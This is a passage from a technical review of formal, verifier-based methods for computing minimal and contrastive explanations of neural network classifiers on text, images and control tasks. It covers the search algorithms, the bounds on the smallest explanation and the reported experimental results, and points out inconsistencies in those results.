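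However, attacks speed up only the checks that fail, where a counterexample exists. The last check has none, so the verifier must prove the prediction safe while most of the words are free to change, and attacks can't help if it times out.

### Branch and bound over the freed words

The second algorithm looks for words to leave free instead of words to fix. La Malfa and colleagues adapted it from a method by Dillig and colleagues (2012) for finding the smallest assignment that makes a formula true. A *universal subset* is a set of words that can all change at once without altering the prediction. The remaining words form a sufficient set. If the universal subset has the highest possible total cost, the remaining words form an optimal robust explanation.

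The search decides for each word whether to free it or leave it fixed. The number L is the cost that the newly freed words have to exceed to improve on the best result so far:

```
search(free, candidates, L):
    if no candidates remain, or they cost L or less in total:
        return the empty set
    best ← empty set
    w ← one of the candidates
    query the verifier on B(free ∪ {w})
    if proved:
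        Y ← search(free ∪ {w}, candidates without w, L − cost(w))
        if cost(Y) + cost(w) > L:
            best ← Y ∪ {w}
            L ← cost(best)
    Y ← search(free, candidates without w, L)
    if cost(Y) > L: best ← Y
    return best
```

The program starts with no free words, all words as candidates and L = 0. On the rule list, with equal costs and the features in order from 5 to 1, it makes seven queries:

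| Query | Features freed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | proved |
| 2 | 4, 5 | proved |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5 | proved |
| 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | counterexample |
| 5 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | counterexample |
| 6 | 2, 4, 5 | proved |
| 7 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | proved |

In this order, the search's first five queries match those of the deletion loop and lead to the same minimal explanation, {1, 2}. The deletion loop stops there, but the search goes back, leaves feature 3 fixed, and finds that it can free the other four. It then stops without further queries, because leaving feature 4 or 5 fixed could free at most four features. In the order from 1 to 5, the deletion loop finds {3} at once, and the search confirms it after five queries.

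In the worst case, the search still examines exponentially many sets. La Malfa and colleagues reduce the work in two ways. When costs differ, they consider the highest-cost words first. They also test each remaining candidate together with the words already free, and drop it if the verifier finds a counterexample. Monotonicity justifies dropping it, since a word that cannot join the current free set cannot join a larger one.

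The search could handle a timeout better than the hitting set loop. Once it has finished its first branch, it has a sufficient set it could return if time ran out. It can also treat an undecided query as a counterexample and leave the word fixed in that branch. The result is still sufficient, although a lower-cost explanation may exist.

La Malfa and colleagues do not use these advantages. They assume in their pseudocode that every query returns yes or no, and they record an interrupted run as a timeout that produced no explanation.

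### Networks, texts and verifiers

The experiments cover three datasets, which contain sentences from film reviews (SST), longer film reviews (IMDB), and tweets. La Malfa and colleagues trained fully connected and convolutional networks with three to six layers and at most 20,000 parameters. Accuracy on test texts ranged from 69% to 89%.

The researchers explained classifier predictions on 40 texts per dataset, half positive and half negative. The texts had 10 to 50 words for SST and Twitter and 25 to 100 for IMDB. The researchers chose them by hand, including some that express a very strong opinion and others with double negations or mixed feelings, which classifiers often get wrong. The results illustrate a range of cases but do not estimate how the method performs on an average review.

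La Malfa and colleagues used two verifiers to answer the queries. Marabou was fast on fully connected networks but needed a lot of memory for convolutional ones, so they used Neurify for those. Neurify accepts only square two-dimensional inputs, which is awkward for text. Each search ran on a single processor thread. They set a two-hour limit when comparing the algorithms.

Many of the explanations make sense to a reader and consist mostly of words that carry the opinion. Networks with higher accuracy or longer inputs gave better explanations. Weaker networks produced explanations with words such as "film" and "and". These words point to a flaw in the network rather than the method, unless the box caused them to be included.

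Explanations can also help trace an error. One network classified "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative. La Malfa and colleagues conclude from the explanation of this result that the network relied on "not" as a sign of a negative opinion and did not account for "not" reversing "dreadful".

### How long the searches took

La Malfa and colleagues report running times, in seconds, for five texts they selected to show the benefit of sparse attacks. The perturbation sets are ε-balls.

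| Text | ε | Hitting sets, plain | Hitting sets with attacks | Universal subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| insanely hilarious! | 0.05 | 87.66 | 8.67 | 47.56 |
| this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected | 0.05 | 114.99 | 10.49 | 0.44 |
| this one is baaaaad movie! | 0.05 | timeout | 79.2 | 0.79 |
| so your entire day was spent doing chores ay??!! […] | 0.1 | timeout | 1,520.80 | 0.44 |
| I just seen ur tweetz plz write bak […] | 0.05 | timeout | 159.11 | 930.83 |

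The plain loop timed out on three of the five texts. With sparse attacks, it solved all five and was 10 to 11 times as fast on the two it had already solved. On the third text, the attacks cut the time from more than two hours to 79 seconds.

The universal subset search also solved all five texts and was the fastest method on three of them. On the fourth text it took less than half a second, while the hitting set loop with attacks took 25 minutes. On the last text the hitting set loop was almost six times as fast as the universal subset search. This is probably because the universal subset search soon runs out of candidates when only a few words can change without affecting the prediction, whereas the hitting set loop starts close to a solution when fixing a few words is enough.

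A second comparison shows how the cost rises with the size of the ball:

| ε | Explanation length | Hitting sets, seconds | Universal subsets, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 ± 5 | 63.70 ± 63.69 | 8.08 ± 7.9 |
| 0.05 | 5.5 ± 4.5 | 339.96 ± 334.66 | 176.22 ± 175.92 |
| 0.1 | 7.5 ± 2.5 | 3,563.4 ± 3,535.84 | 2,539.75 ± 2,539.14 |

The reported time rose 56-fold for hitting sets and 314-fold for universal subsets from the smallest ball to the largest. A larger ball makes individual queries harder and can change how many queries the search needs.

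The ± values look more like half the distance between the smallest and largest values than standard deviations, because for the running times each is almost as large as the number before it. The number before each ± would then be the midpoint. On this reading, the explanations range from 0 to 10 words at ε = 0.01, from 1 to 10 at ε = 0.05 and from 5 to 10 at ε = 0.1. The slowest hitting set run at ε = 0.1 would have taken 7,099 seconds, just under the limit of 7,200.

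If this reading is right, each time in the table depends on only two runs, and the typical run could have been much faster or slower than the midpoint. The growth figures then describe the slowest runs, whose times rose from 127 to 7,099 seconds for hitting sets and from 16 to 5,079 seconds for universal subsets. Even these times may be too low, because a run that timed out has no finishing time to include.

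La Malfa and colleagues do not report how many of the 120 texts timed out. They mention that the search with ε-balls was infeasible for a few inputs, which led them to use nearest-neighbour boxes. In one experiment on a network for 50 words, they raised ε step by step and found ranges in which the search timed out. They publish no comparable table of running times for the boxes, so it is unclear how much time switching to boxes saved.

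### Comparison with Anchors

Anchors is a widely used tool that searches for a set of words that nearly always preserves the prediction when the other words are randomly replaced with words generated by a language model. The set's *precision* is the share of these samples that keep the prediction. La Malfa and colleagues computed such sets for SST and Twitter and used a verifier to find which were sufficient for nearest-neighbour boxes.

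| Network | Dataset | k | Average precision | Share that is sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fully connected | SST | 15 | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| fully connected | Twitter | 15 | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| convolutional | SST | 25 | 0.995 | 0% |
| convolutional | Twitter | 25 | 0.971 | 5.4% |

Anchors found sets with a precision of 0.97 to 1.00, but at most 12.5% of them guaranteed the prediction. The samples are small. If each row covers about 40 texts, 12.5% is five texts and 7.5% is three.

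La Malfa and colleagues expected the sets to do better, because the boxes are small compared with the range of replacements that Anchors samples. But Anchors samples only actual words, and the boxes also contain the points between them, so some of the failures may come from points that no text can produce. The comparison proves that high precision does not guarantee the prediction throughout the box. La Malfa and colleagues also point out that the designers of Anchors never intended it to give such a guarantee. The comparison does not establish how often replacing words with their neighbours would change the prediction.

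The same algorithms can repair a set that fails. The program searches only among sets that contain all the words Anchors chose, and returns the one with the fewest additional words. The extended set is sufficient, but it may not be a minimal explanation, because some of the original words may be unnecessary. For example, if a tool had chosen feature 4 of the rule list, the repaired set would be {3, 4}, although {3} alone is sufficient.

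### Testing for bias by excluding words

A classifier should not label a film review positive or negative because of a name in it. La Malfa and colleagues use Darwiche and Hirth's definition of a biased decision, with names as protected features, and restrict the changes to the ball or box. Under this restriction, a decision is still biased exactly when every sufficient set contains a protected word.

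To run the test, the program gives each protected word a weight greater than that of all the unprotected words combined. The explanation with the lowest total weight then contains a protected word only if every explanation does. For example, in the ten-word text "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida", with ε = 0.05, "Derrida" can be given a weight of 10 and every other word a weight of 1. A sufficient set without the name then has a total weight of at most 9. The search returned seven words that include "Derrida", so the prediction depends on the name.

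Because of the duality between the two kinds of explanation, a single robustness query that lets only the protected words change gives the same yes-or-no answer. The full search takes more computation, but it also identifies which other words combine with the name to guarantee the prediction.

If the verifier proves that the protected words cannot change the prediction, the proof covers every neighbour of those words. A counterexample is weaker evidence, because it may be a point that matches no word. For "Derrida", moving the name's vector by 0.05 or less can change the prediction, but La Malfa and colleagues do not report whether any other word lies that close.

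With only one protected word, running the network once for each possible replacement would easily settle this. They found two more biased decisions with nearest-neighbour boxes, one with k = 27 and one with k = 375. A box around 375 neighbours can be large and may well include words with little connection to the name, so the second result is weaker evidence of bias than the first.

### How much text the regions contain

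Researchers who verify language models have since measured how many real sentences fall inside such regions. Casadio and colleagues call the mismatch between a region of vectors and the texts it is meant to represent the *embedding gap*. They trained small networks on two tasks, recognising medical questions and questions about whether the speaker is a robot. Each input was a vector of 30 numbers representing a whole sentence.

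The study compared cubes of two sizes with boxes drawn around automatic rewordings of a sentence. It used two verifiers to try to prove each region safe, and a large set of new rewordings to estimate how much relevant text the regions contain. A dash means that no result was reported for that combination.

| Task and region | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou | New rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|
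| Robot questions, cubes with ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | – | 1.95% |
| Robot questions, cubes with ε = 0.05 | 0% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Robot questions, boxes around word edits | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
| Medical, cubes with ε = 0.005 | 97.86% | – | 0.09% |
| Medical, cubes with ε = 0.05 | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Medical, boxes around rephrased sentences | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |

Nearly all the small cubes were safe, but they contained almost no new sentences. On the medical task, only 10 of 11,209 rewordings fell inside one. The larger cubes contained far more, but the verifiers could prove few of these cubes safe. Boxes around rewordings contained more new sentences than the larger cubes, and the verifiers could prove more of the boxes safe. On the robot questions, the boxes had about the same average volume as the larger cubes, so they did better because of their shape. The test favours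 these boxes somewhat, because the same kinds of edits produced both the boxes and the new sentences.

The choice of verifier also mattered. ERAN is incomplete, so it can leave a safe region undecided however long it runs. On the larger medical cubes, Marabou proved safe about a third of all regions that ERAN had left undecided. A deletion loop using ERAN would have kept a word after each such query, even though the prediction was safe.

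More recent studies of larger networks find that the certified balls are often too small to contain a second word. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) warns that a ball around one sentence may contain no other valid sentence. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) verified properties of BERT-tiny, a small transformer, with ε between 0.001 and 0.002, only 3% to 7% of the distance at which one token could turn into another. In *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026), the certified radius of 0.0001 is well below the average distance between a word and the same word with one letter missing, although comparing distances gives only a rough idea of which edits are possible.

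In such a ball, freeing a word does not allow any replacement. An explanation can then be short because the perturbation set allows almost no change, and the omitted words may still matter. The running times for ε = 0.01 need the same caution, since La Malfa and colleagues do not give the distances between words in their embeddings. Nearest-neighbour boxes avoid this problem because they are built to contain the replacements.

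One can also train the embedding so that the ball contains the right words. Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, pulled words such as "man" and "woman" close together before they trained a transformer to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For each sentence, they used a binary search to find the largest ball that their verifier could prove safe. They counted the sentence as certified only if that ball contained all the related words.

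Chen and colleagues certified 90% of 50 sentences for a network with eight transformer blocks but only 12% for one with ten, although both networks had an accuracy of 88%. Because their verifier is incomplete, they can't tell whether the deeper network treats the words differently or is just harder to verify. An explanation algorithm couldn't distinguish these cases either, so it would have to keep the words in question.

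Counterexamples in a region of vectors are equally hard to interpret. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) enclosed the internal representations of harmful prompts in either one large box or several smaller ones. They found a counterexample in every configuration but could not trace any of these back to a text.

Tighter regions would remove some of these points. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) considers an attacker who can change only a few features. If two features can each move by up to 1 but only one may change, the surrounding box includes the corner (1, 1), where both have changed. The convex hull is a diamond that excludes this corner. Using the hull made a verifier 3.16 times as fast on average on its hardest benchmarks. The equivalent for text would limit how many freed words can change at once. Monotonicity would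 still hold, but the explanation would guarantee nothing if more words changed than the limit allows.

*S-GBT* (2026) defines robustness using only replacements with actual words, which excludes embedding points that match no word. Each word may be replaced only by one of its k nearest neighbours within a set distance, and the prediction must stay the same for every resulting text. Because the neighbours are chosen by embedding distance, a permitted replacement may still change the meaning. Testing every combination of replacements is feasible only for the shortest texts.

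## Bounding the smallest explanation when the hitting set is incomplete

When a search for the smallest explanation runs out of time, it has usually found many sets of features that can flip the prediction. Every explanation must include at least one feature from each of these sets, so even an incomplete collection limits how small an explanation can be. Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, use this limit to judge the size of an explanation found by a deletion loop. They can prove, for example, that it has at most 1.4 times as many features as the smallest one, without finding the smallest one.

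### Why a partial list gives a lower bound

Let L be a list of feature sets that can each flip the prediction, and let h(L) be the size of the smallest set that hits all of them. The duality proof shows that every sufficient set hits every set that can flip the prediction. A smallest explanation is sufficient, so it hits everything in L and has at least h(L) features. This bound holds even if L is incomplete or its members aren't minimal.

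The bound h(L) never falls as the search adds sets to L, because any hitting set of the longer list also hits the shorter one. Once L contains every contrastive explanation, h(L) equals the size of the smallest explanation.

For the rule list with five features and the input (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), finding only the set {1, 3} shows that every explanation has at least one feature. Adding {2, 3} leaves this lower bound at one, since {3} hits both sets. If the deletion loop has returned {1, 2}, that explanation is at most twice as large as the smallest. If it has returned {3}, no explanation can be smaller, so the program can stop searching.

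The bound is valid only if changing the features in each set in L can flip the prediction, so a program may add a set only when the solver finds a counterexample, not when it times out.

### An upper and a lower process

Bassan and Katz run two processes side by side:

```
upper process:
    run the deletion loop
    upper ← number of features not yet freed

lower process:
    for each feature i:
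        query the verifier on B({i})
        if counterexample: add i to singles
    for each pair {i, j} with neither feature in singles:
        query the verifier on B({i, j})
        if counterexample: add {i, j} to pairs
    lower ← size of singles
            + size of the smallest set that hits every pair
```

The two parts of the lower bound can be added because no recorded pair contains a feature that flips the prediction by itself. An explanation must contain every such feature, plus other features to hit the pairs.

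The ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound limits how much larger the explanation can be than the smallest one. If the explanation has 7 features and the lower bound is 5, the explanation is at most 7/5 = 1.4 times the size of the smallest. The algorithm can't guarantee a small ratio in advance. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that, for ReLU networks with n features, finding a sufficient set within a factor of n^(1/2 − δ) of the smallest is Σ2P-hard for every δ > 0. Bassan and Katz avoid this obstacle by measuring the ratio for each input after the search.

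The lower process runs the easiest queries. With only one or two features free, few ReLUs are unstable, so the verifier usually finishes quickly. However, the number of queries can be large. An image of 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs, and checking them all would take 51 minutes at a hundredth of a second each. Checking sets of three could raise the bound further, but there are about 80 million of them.

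### Pairs and vertex covers

Finding the smallest set that hits every pair is a well-known graph problem. Each feature is a point, and each pair is a line between two points. A *vertex cover* is a set of points that touches every line, so a smallest vertex cover is a smallest hitting set of the pairs. In the rule list, the lines run from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 3, and point 3 touches both.

This problem is still NP-hard, but Bassan and Katz point out that MaxSAT and mixed-integer solvers often handle it quickly. For large inputs, they suggest a greedy method that picks any line, takes both endpoints, discards every line touching either endpoint, and repeats until none remain. Picking m lines gives a cover of 2m points. The chosen lines share no points, so every cover needs at least m points. The smallest cover therefore has between m and 2m points, and only m is a safe lower bound.

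On the rule list, the greedy method might pick the line from 1 to 3 and return the cover {1, 3}. This cover has two features, but {3} alone is an explanation, so the cover's size is not a valid lower bound on the size of an explanation. Bassan and Katz used the greedy method in their experiments but do not specify whether they counted the lines it picked or the features in the cover. If they counted the features, the true guarantees are weaker than the reported ones by a factor of at most two.

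### Why timeouts do not invalidate the bounds

An undecided query in the upper process leaves a feature fixed that the loop might have freed, so the upper bound may be higher than necessary. In the lower process, an undecided query adds nothing to the list, so the lower bound may be lower than necessary. The size of the smallest explanation still lies between the two bounds in both cases. It also does if the whole run stops early, because both bounds are valid throughout the run.

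Later counterexamples can make up for some of the losses in the lower process. Suppose feature 8 alone can flip the prediction, but the verifier times out on it. Every pair that contains feature 8 can then flip the prediction too. If the verifier finds counterexamples for a few of these pairs, the smallest cover will usually include feature 8, so the bound accounts for it despite the timeout.

If the solver times out, the explanation is not proven minimal. The ratio depends only on sizes, so it can be small even if the explanation contains features that a longer run would have removed.

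### Fewer queries for the deletion loop

The upper process is slower because its perturbation sets grow with every feature it frees. Bassan and Katz sort the features with LIME and try to free the least important first. They also pass information from the lower process to the upper one, so the loop can keep every feature in singles without a query. Once it has freed one feature of a pair, it must keep the other. On the rule list, freeing feature 3 means the loop must keep features 1 and 2, so it needs three queries instead of five.

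Another shortcut starts from a counterexample that the loop has already found. The program holds the freed features at their values in that counterexample and lets one remaining feature vary. If the prediction can still change, that feature belongs in the explanation. The query is as fast as those for singles because only one feature varies. The shortcut can't show that a feature is unnecessary, because that proof has to cover all values of the freed features.

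The program also uses a binary search to find the first feature in the order that has to stay, so that one query can free several features. When Bassan and Katz switched off each technique in turn, they found that the search around counterexamples contributed most to the number of features settled, and the binary search to producing small explanations early.

### Results on digits and clothing

Bassan and Katz tested the method on one network for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Both networks take 784 pixels and have hidden layers of 30 and 10 neurons. Their accuracies are 96.6% and 87.6%, respectively. For each network, they explained the 100 images with the smallest gap between the two highest class scores. Each run had one hour on a single processor core and used Marabou as the verifier.

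The paper compares the new method with a reimplementation of the deletion loop of Ignatiev and colleagues that uses the same verifier and feature order. On the digits, the new method settled 40.4% more features on average within the hour, produced explanations that were 9.7% smaller, and timed out on 10% fewer images. The paper's introduction describes the method as often running 40% faster than existing tools, but the 40.4% is the increase in features settled in a fixed time.

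After an hour, the average ratio was 1.61 for digits. For clothing, it was 1.19 according to the main text and 1.23 according to an appendix table. Only 16% of the digit runs finished, so many of those explanations may still contain unnecessary pixels, but each has a guarantee about its size. If the lower bounds counted whole greedy covers, the correct average for digits could be as high as 3.22.

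The choice of images probably helped as well. When two classes nearly tie, changing a single pixel is more likely to flip the prediction, which raises the lower bound. Bassan and Katz chose such images because explanations matter most when the network is unsure, and because the explanations tend to be larger. The ratio for a typical image could be worse.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as significantly slower than VeriX+, a more recent program for explaining image classifiers, and notes that the method's code is not public. Bassan and Katz are co-authors of *FAME*.

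### Grouping pixels into bundles

A list of several hundred pixels is hard to read, so Bassan and Katz also divide each image into *bundles*, groups of related pixels that the program fixes or frees together. They form the bundles with quickshift, an image-segmentation method. The pixels in a bundle explanation always form a sufficient set, but some of them may be unnecessary.

Suppose the bundles of the rule list are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}. Fixing {3, 4} guarantees the prediction, and no smaller choice of bundles does. Feature 4 is included only because it shares a bundle with feature 3.

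The bundle explanation {3, 4} is as small as a bundle explanation can be, because the only alternative, {1, 2}, also has two features, but it is twice the size of the ordinary explanation {3}. Comparing bundle explanations with ordinary ones requires a cautious lower bound. If changing a bundle can flip the prediction, this shows only that an ordinary explanation must contain at least one of the bundle's pixels, so the whole bundle adds just one to the bound.

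| | Digits, pixels | Digits, bundles | Clothing, pixels | Clothing, bundles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs finished within an hour | 16% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average seconds per run | 3,264.5 | 115.3 | 140.8 | 119.6 |
| Ratio to smallest explanation | 1.61 | 5.13 | 1.23 | 1.62 |
| Ratio to smallest bundle explanation | – | 1.49 | – | 1.15 |

On digits, bundles reduced the average running time by a factor of 28, and the true factor is larger because the hour limit cut off most of the pixel runs. On clothing, they saved little time because the pixel runs were already fast. Part of the 5.13 ratio comes from the extra pixels in each bundle and part from a lower bound that counts one pixel per bundle. The experiment can't separate the two, so the ratio doesn't show that the bundle explanations are five times too large.

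### When the bounds stay far apart

Singles and pairs provide little information about a prediction that only larger changes can flip. For example, the earlier 20-feature classifier keeps its prediction as long as at least ten features keep their values. Every contrastive explanation therefore has eleven features, and the lower process finds no singles or pairs. The bound stays at zero and the ratio is undefined, even if every query finishes. The same can happen if each pixel's value may change only slightly, because a small change to one or two pixels rarely alters a prediction.

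Larger contrastive sets also make the lower bound less precise. If each set has at most k features, the greedy method can return a hitting set k times as large as the smallest one, so its size must be divided by k to give a safe lower bound.

Boumazouza and colleagues measure how many features in a sufficient set might still be superfluous, which is easier than bounding the smallest explanation. They use adversarial attacks to find features that must stay, and count the rest. At most that many features can be removed to reach a minimal explanation within the set, but a smaller explanation may exist that uses features outside it.

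The number of unsettled features can also be a loose bound on how many VeriX+ will remove. On a convolutional network for traffic signs, the sufficient sets had 322 features on average, and the attacks left about 220 of them unsettled. A final run of VeriX+ removed none of these. On a fully connected network for digits, 44 of 225 features were unsettled, and VeriX+ removed fewer than one on average.

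### Explaining a sequence of decisions

When a network controls a robot, each decision affects what the robot senses next. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), also from Katz's group, extends minimal explanations to sequences of decisions. An explanation of a k-step run is a set of features from each of the k states such that, if those features keep their values, the network must choose the same k actions. *Transition rules* describe which states can follow one another. For example, when the robot moves one cell to the right, its horizontal position must increase by one.

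Testing such an explanation directly with the verifier requires a copy of the network for every step, linked by the transition rules. One of the tested controllers has 8 inputs and 16 hidden neurons. For a run of 14 steps, the query has 112 inputs and 224 hidden neurons, so the number of possible sign combinations grows from about 65,000 to about 10^67.

Explaining each step separately and joining the results takes much less computation. The joined set is sufficient but often larger than necessary. Suppose the rule list controls a device that is in state (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) twice in a row, and feature 3 can't change between the steps. The smallest explanation of each step is {3}, so the joined set fixes feature 3 at both steps, even though fixing it at step 1 also fixes it at step 2.

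A third method shrinks the explanation of step 1 while all later states stay fixed, then continues with step 2, and so on. The features it has already chosen guarantee the earlier actions, so each query needs only one copy of the network.

The paper presents the result as minimal, but its argument doesn't account for the fact that a later state can also restrict an earlier one. In the two-step example, suppose the loop tries to free feature 3 first at step 1 and last at step 2. It returns features 1 and 2 at step 1 and feature 3 at step 2. Feature 3 at step 2 would have been enough on its own, because the feature must have had the same value at step 1. The result is still sufficient, so the guarantee about the actions holds.

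### Building contrastive sets backwards

The fourth method uses contrastive explanations to search for the smallest explanation. It lists the contrastive explanations of each step alone, using one copy of the network, and then checks whether the transition rules allow those changes. If they allow a change while all earlier states stay the same, the set is a contrastive explanation for the whole run. Otherwise, the method goes back a step and searches for features that must also change there, repeating this until no earlier change is necessary. If no earlier change makes the set possible, the method drops it.

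In the two-step example, changing features 1 and 3 at step 2 would flip the second action. Feature 3 can't change only at step 2, so the program adds feature 3 at step 1 to the set. It does the same for features 2 and 3 at step 2. With the sets {1, 3} and {2, 3} at step 1, this gives four sets. All four contain feature 3 at step 1, so the minimum hitting set is that single feature. In the experiments, the MaxSAT solver RC2 computed the hitting sets.

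This approach avoids the large query when changes depend on only a few earlier steps, since each query covers only the steps the set has reached. If a change depends on the entire run, the last query is as large as the one the method was meant to avoid. Each step back may also require testing every subset of the previous state's features. That is at most 256 subsets for 8 features, but an image would have far too many to test. The method also assumes that later states don't restrict earlier ones.

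A missing contrastive set matters more here than in the two-process scheme. If every listed set were valid, the size of the hitting set would still be a lower bound on the size of the smallest explanation, but the hitting set might not be a sufficient explanation. A final robustness query could check whether it is. In the experiments, the time limit applied to the whole run, and the paper counts an unfinished run as unsolved without reporting its lower bound.

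### Results on two navigation tasks

*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* tests the four methods on GridWorld, in which an agent crosses a grid with obstacles, and on TurtleBot, a robot that steers by distance sensors. The TurtleBot networks have 9 inputs and two layers of 32 neurons. The researchers recorded 100 runs for each task, which lasted 6 to 14 steps in GridWorld and 6 to 8 in TurtleBot. Cutting each run off after every step gave 931 GridWorld sequences and 647 TurtleBot sequences to explain. The time limit was three hours per step, or 42 hours for a sequence of 14 steps. Sizes and times in the table are averages over the sequences that finished.

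| Method and goal | GridWorld: finished | Features | Seconds | TurtleBot: finished | Features | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large query, minimal | 98% | 33 | 304 | 91.2% | 6 | 1,084 |
| Separate steps, minimal for each step | 99.9% | 34 | 1 | 100% | 24 | 1 |
| Forward, minimal | 99.7% | 18 | 1 | 97.1% | 6 | 764 |
| One large query, smallest | 29.8% | 14 | 405 | 27.1% | 6 | 2,228 |
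| Separate steps, smallest for each step | 98.3% | 35 | 4 | 100% | 17 | 77 |
| Forward, smallest | 17.9% | 7 | 1,396 | 28.8% | 6 | 637 |
| Backward contrastive sets, smallest | 99.7% | 7 | 39 | 96.8% | 5 | 267 |

The backward method finished on nearly every sequence, while the other two searches for a smallest explanation of the whole run finished on fewer than a third. Explaining each step separately was the most reliable, but it produced explanations three to five times as large as the backward method's. In one 8-step GridWorld run, the smallest explanation had 5 of 64 features. It fixed part of the agent's position at the first step and one obstacle sensor at the sixth.

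The TurtleBot task suits methods that use transition rules. In every step except possibly the last, the robot only turns, and each turn shifts the sensor readings by one position. Fixing a few readings at the first step therefore fixes many later ones.

Some of the GridWorld sizes are hard to reconcile. For the same sequence, the large query and the backward method should find smallest explanations of equal size, but the largest of these has 32 features with the large query and 16 with the backward method. The backward method left only about three sequences unsolved, which is probably too few to explain the difference in the averages. In the search for minimal explanations, the large query also returned one set of 112 features, which is every feature of a 14-step run. A deletion loop returns such a set if it never gets a proof, so some queries may have timed out in runs that the table lists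 as finished.

The contrastive sets also provide a quick test for other explanation tools, because a sufficient set of features must include at least one feature from each of them. When LIME and SHAP chose as many features as the backward method had used, their choices often failed this test, even for a single step, and failed far more often as the runs grew longer.

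## Listing explanations of image classifiers within a fixed distance

By the end of 2024, researchers could compute single explanations for networks that classify images of about a thousand pixels, but could list only a small fraction of each image's explanations. In *Distance-Restricted Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2024) limited every change to within a fixed distance ε of the original image and spread the queries over many processors. A follow-up from December 2024, *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, used the same approach to list 100 contrastive explanations per image.

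### Robustness tools as verifiers

In the 2019 experiments on digits, the program had to translate the whole network into constraints for a general-purpose solver. If the changed image must stay within distance ε, each query becomes a standard question about adversarial examples, and other researchers had already built fast tools to answer such questions. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, showed that any such tool can test explanations if it can keep some features fixed, reports only real counterexamples, and finds a counterexample whenever one exists.

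The first condition is easy to meet because most tools accept a lower and an upper bound for each pixel, and setting both to the original value fixes the pixel. A tool with a time limit violates the third condition, so Huang and Marques-Silva keep a feature fixed after a timeout, as the deletion loop usually does.

They tested the idea on 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, 15 times as many as the largest networks in the 2019 experiments. One explanation took five queries, with a limit of 4,800 seconds per query, and runs took longer at ε = 0.1 than at ε = 0.05. When only inputs within ε count, finding an explanation is about as hard as deciding robustness, apart from a factor for the number of features, according to *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024). That factor is small for five inputs but not for an image. Limiting the distance makes the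 queries easier, but the explanation guarantees nothing about inputs farther away than ε.

### How explanations change with the radius

A larger ε enlarges every perturbation set, so a set of features that is sufficient at one radius is also sufficient at every smaller radius. The size of the smallest explanation therefore never decreases as ε grows. For example, if 50 pixels guarantee the prediction at ε = 0.1, the same 50 guarantee it at ε = 0.05, so the smallest explanation at ε = 0.05 has at most 50 pixels.

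A minimal explanation at one radius can be insufficient at a larger one. Izza and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier with three numerical features that returns class 1 if 0 < x1 < 2 and 4·x1 ≥ x2 + x3, and class 0 otherwise. It assigns class 1 to the input (1, 1, 1). The table shows the explanations for this prediction when each freed feature can move by up to ε.

| ε | Contrastive explanations | Minimal explanations | Size of the smallest |
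|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none | {} | 0 |
| 0.35 | {1, 2, 3} | {1}, {2}, {3} | 1 |
| 0.45 | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | {1}, {2, 3} | 1 |
| 0.7 | {1} | {1} | 1 |
| 1.5 | {1}, {2, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | 2 |
| 2.5 | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1, 2, 3} | 3 |

At ε = 0.35, x1 can fall to 0.65 while x2 and x3 rise to 1.35. Then 4·x1 is 2.6 and x2 + x3 is 2.7, so the prediction flips. This requires changing all three features, so fixing any one of them preserves the prediction. At ε = 0.45, fixing feature 2 alone is no longer enough, because changing features 1 and 3 can flip the prediction.

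The explanation that a program finds can still get shorter as ε grows. A deletion loop that starts by trying to free feature 1 returns {2, 3} at ε = 0.45 but {1} at ε = 0.7. The number of minimal explanations rises from one to three, then falls back to one by ε = 0.7. As ε grows, the number of sufficient sets never rises, and the number of sets that can flip the prediction never falls. Izza and colleagues prove a proposition that implies this, although they first write that the number of sufficient sets never falls.

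A program that moves to a larger radius can therefore reuse its old counterexamples, which remain valid. Every explanation still has to hit the sets of features they change, although these sets may no longer be minimal. The program has to retest its old minimal explanations.

### Splitting the queries among processors

Extra processors do little for the deletion loop, because each query depends on the outcome of the one before. The algorithm of Izza and colleagues, SwiftXplain, asks several independent queries at once. It maintains a set of features it has decided to keep and an ordered list of candidates, and all other features are free. Fixing the kept features and the candidates together always guarantees the prediction. The main search works in rounds:

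1. Cut the list of candidates into as many chunks as there are processors.
2. On each processor, fix the kept features and all candidates up to the end of one chunk, free the rest, and query the verifier.
3. Find the shortest stretch of candidates that led to a proof, and free every candidate after it. The last chunk of this stretch contains a feature that has to stay.
4. Split that chunk in the same way until only one feature is left, and keep it.
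5. Start again with the candidates that came before that feature, and stop when none remain or when the kept features are sufficient by themselves.

This is a parallel form of binary search. It works because the outcomes switch from counterexample to proof only once as the stretch gets longer. The program can therefore cancel queries for longer stretches after a proof and for shorter stretches after a counterexample.

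On the rule list with five features, five processors would start with these queries:

| Processor | Features fixed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | counterexample |
| 2 | 1, 2 | proved |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | proved |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | proved |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | proved |

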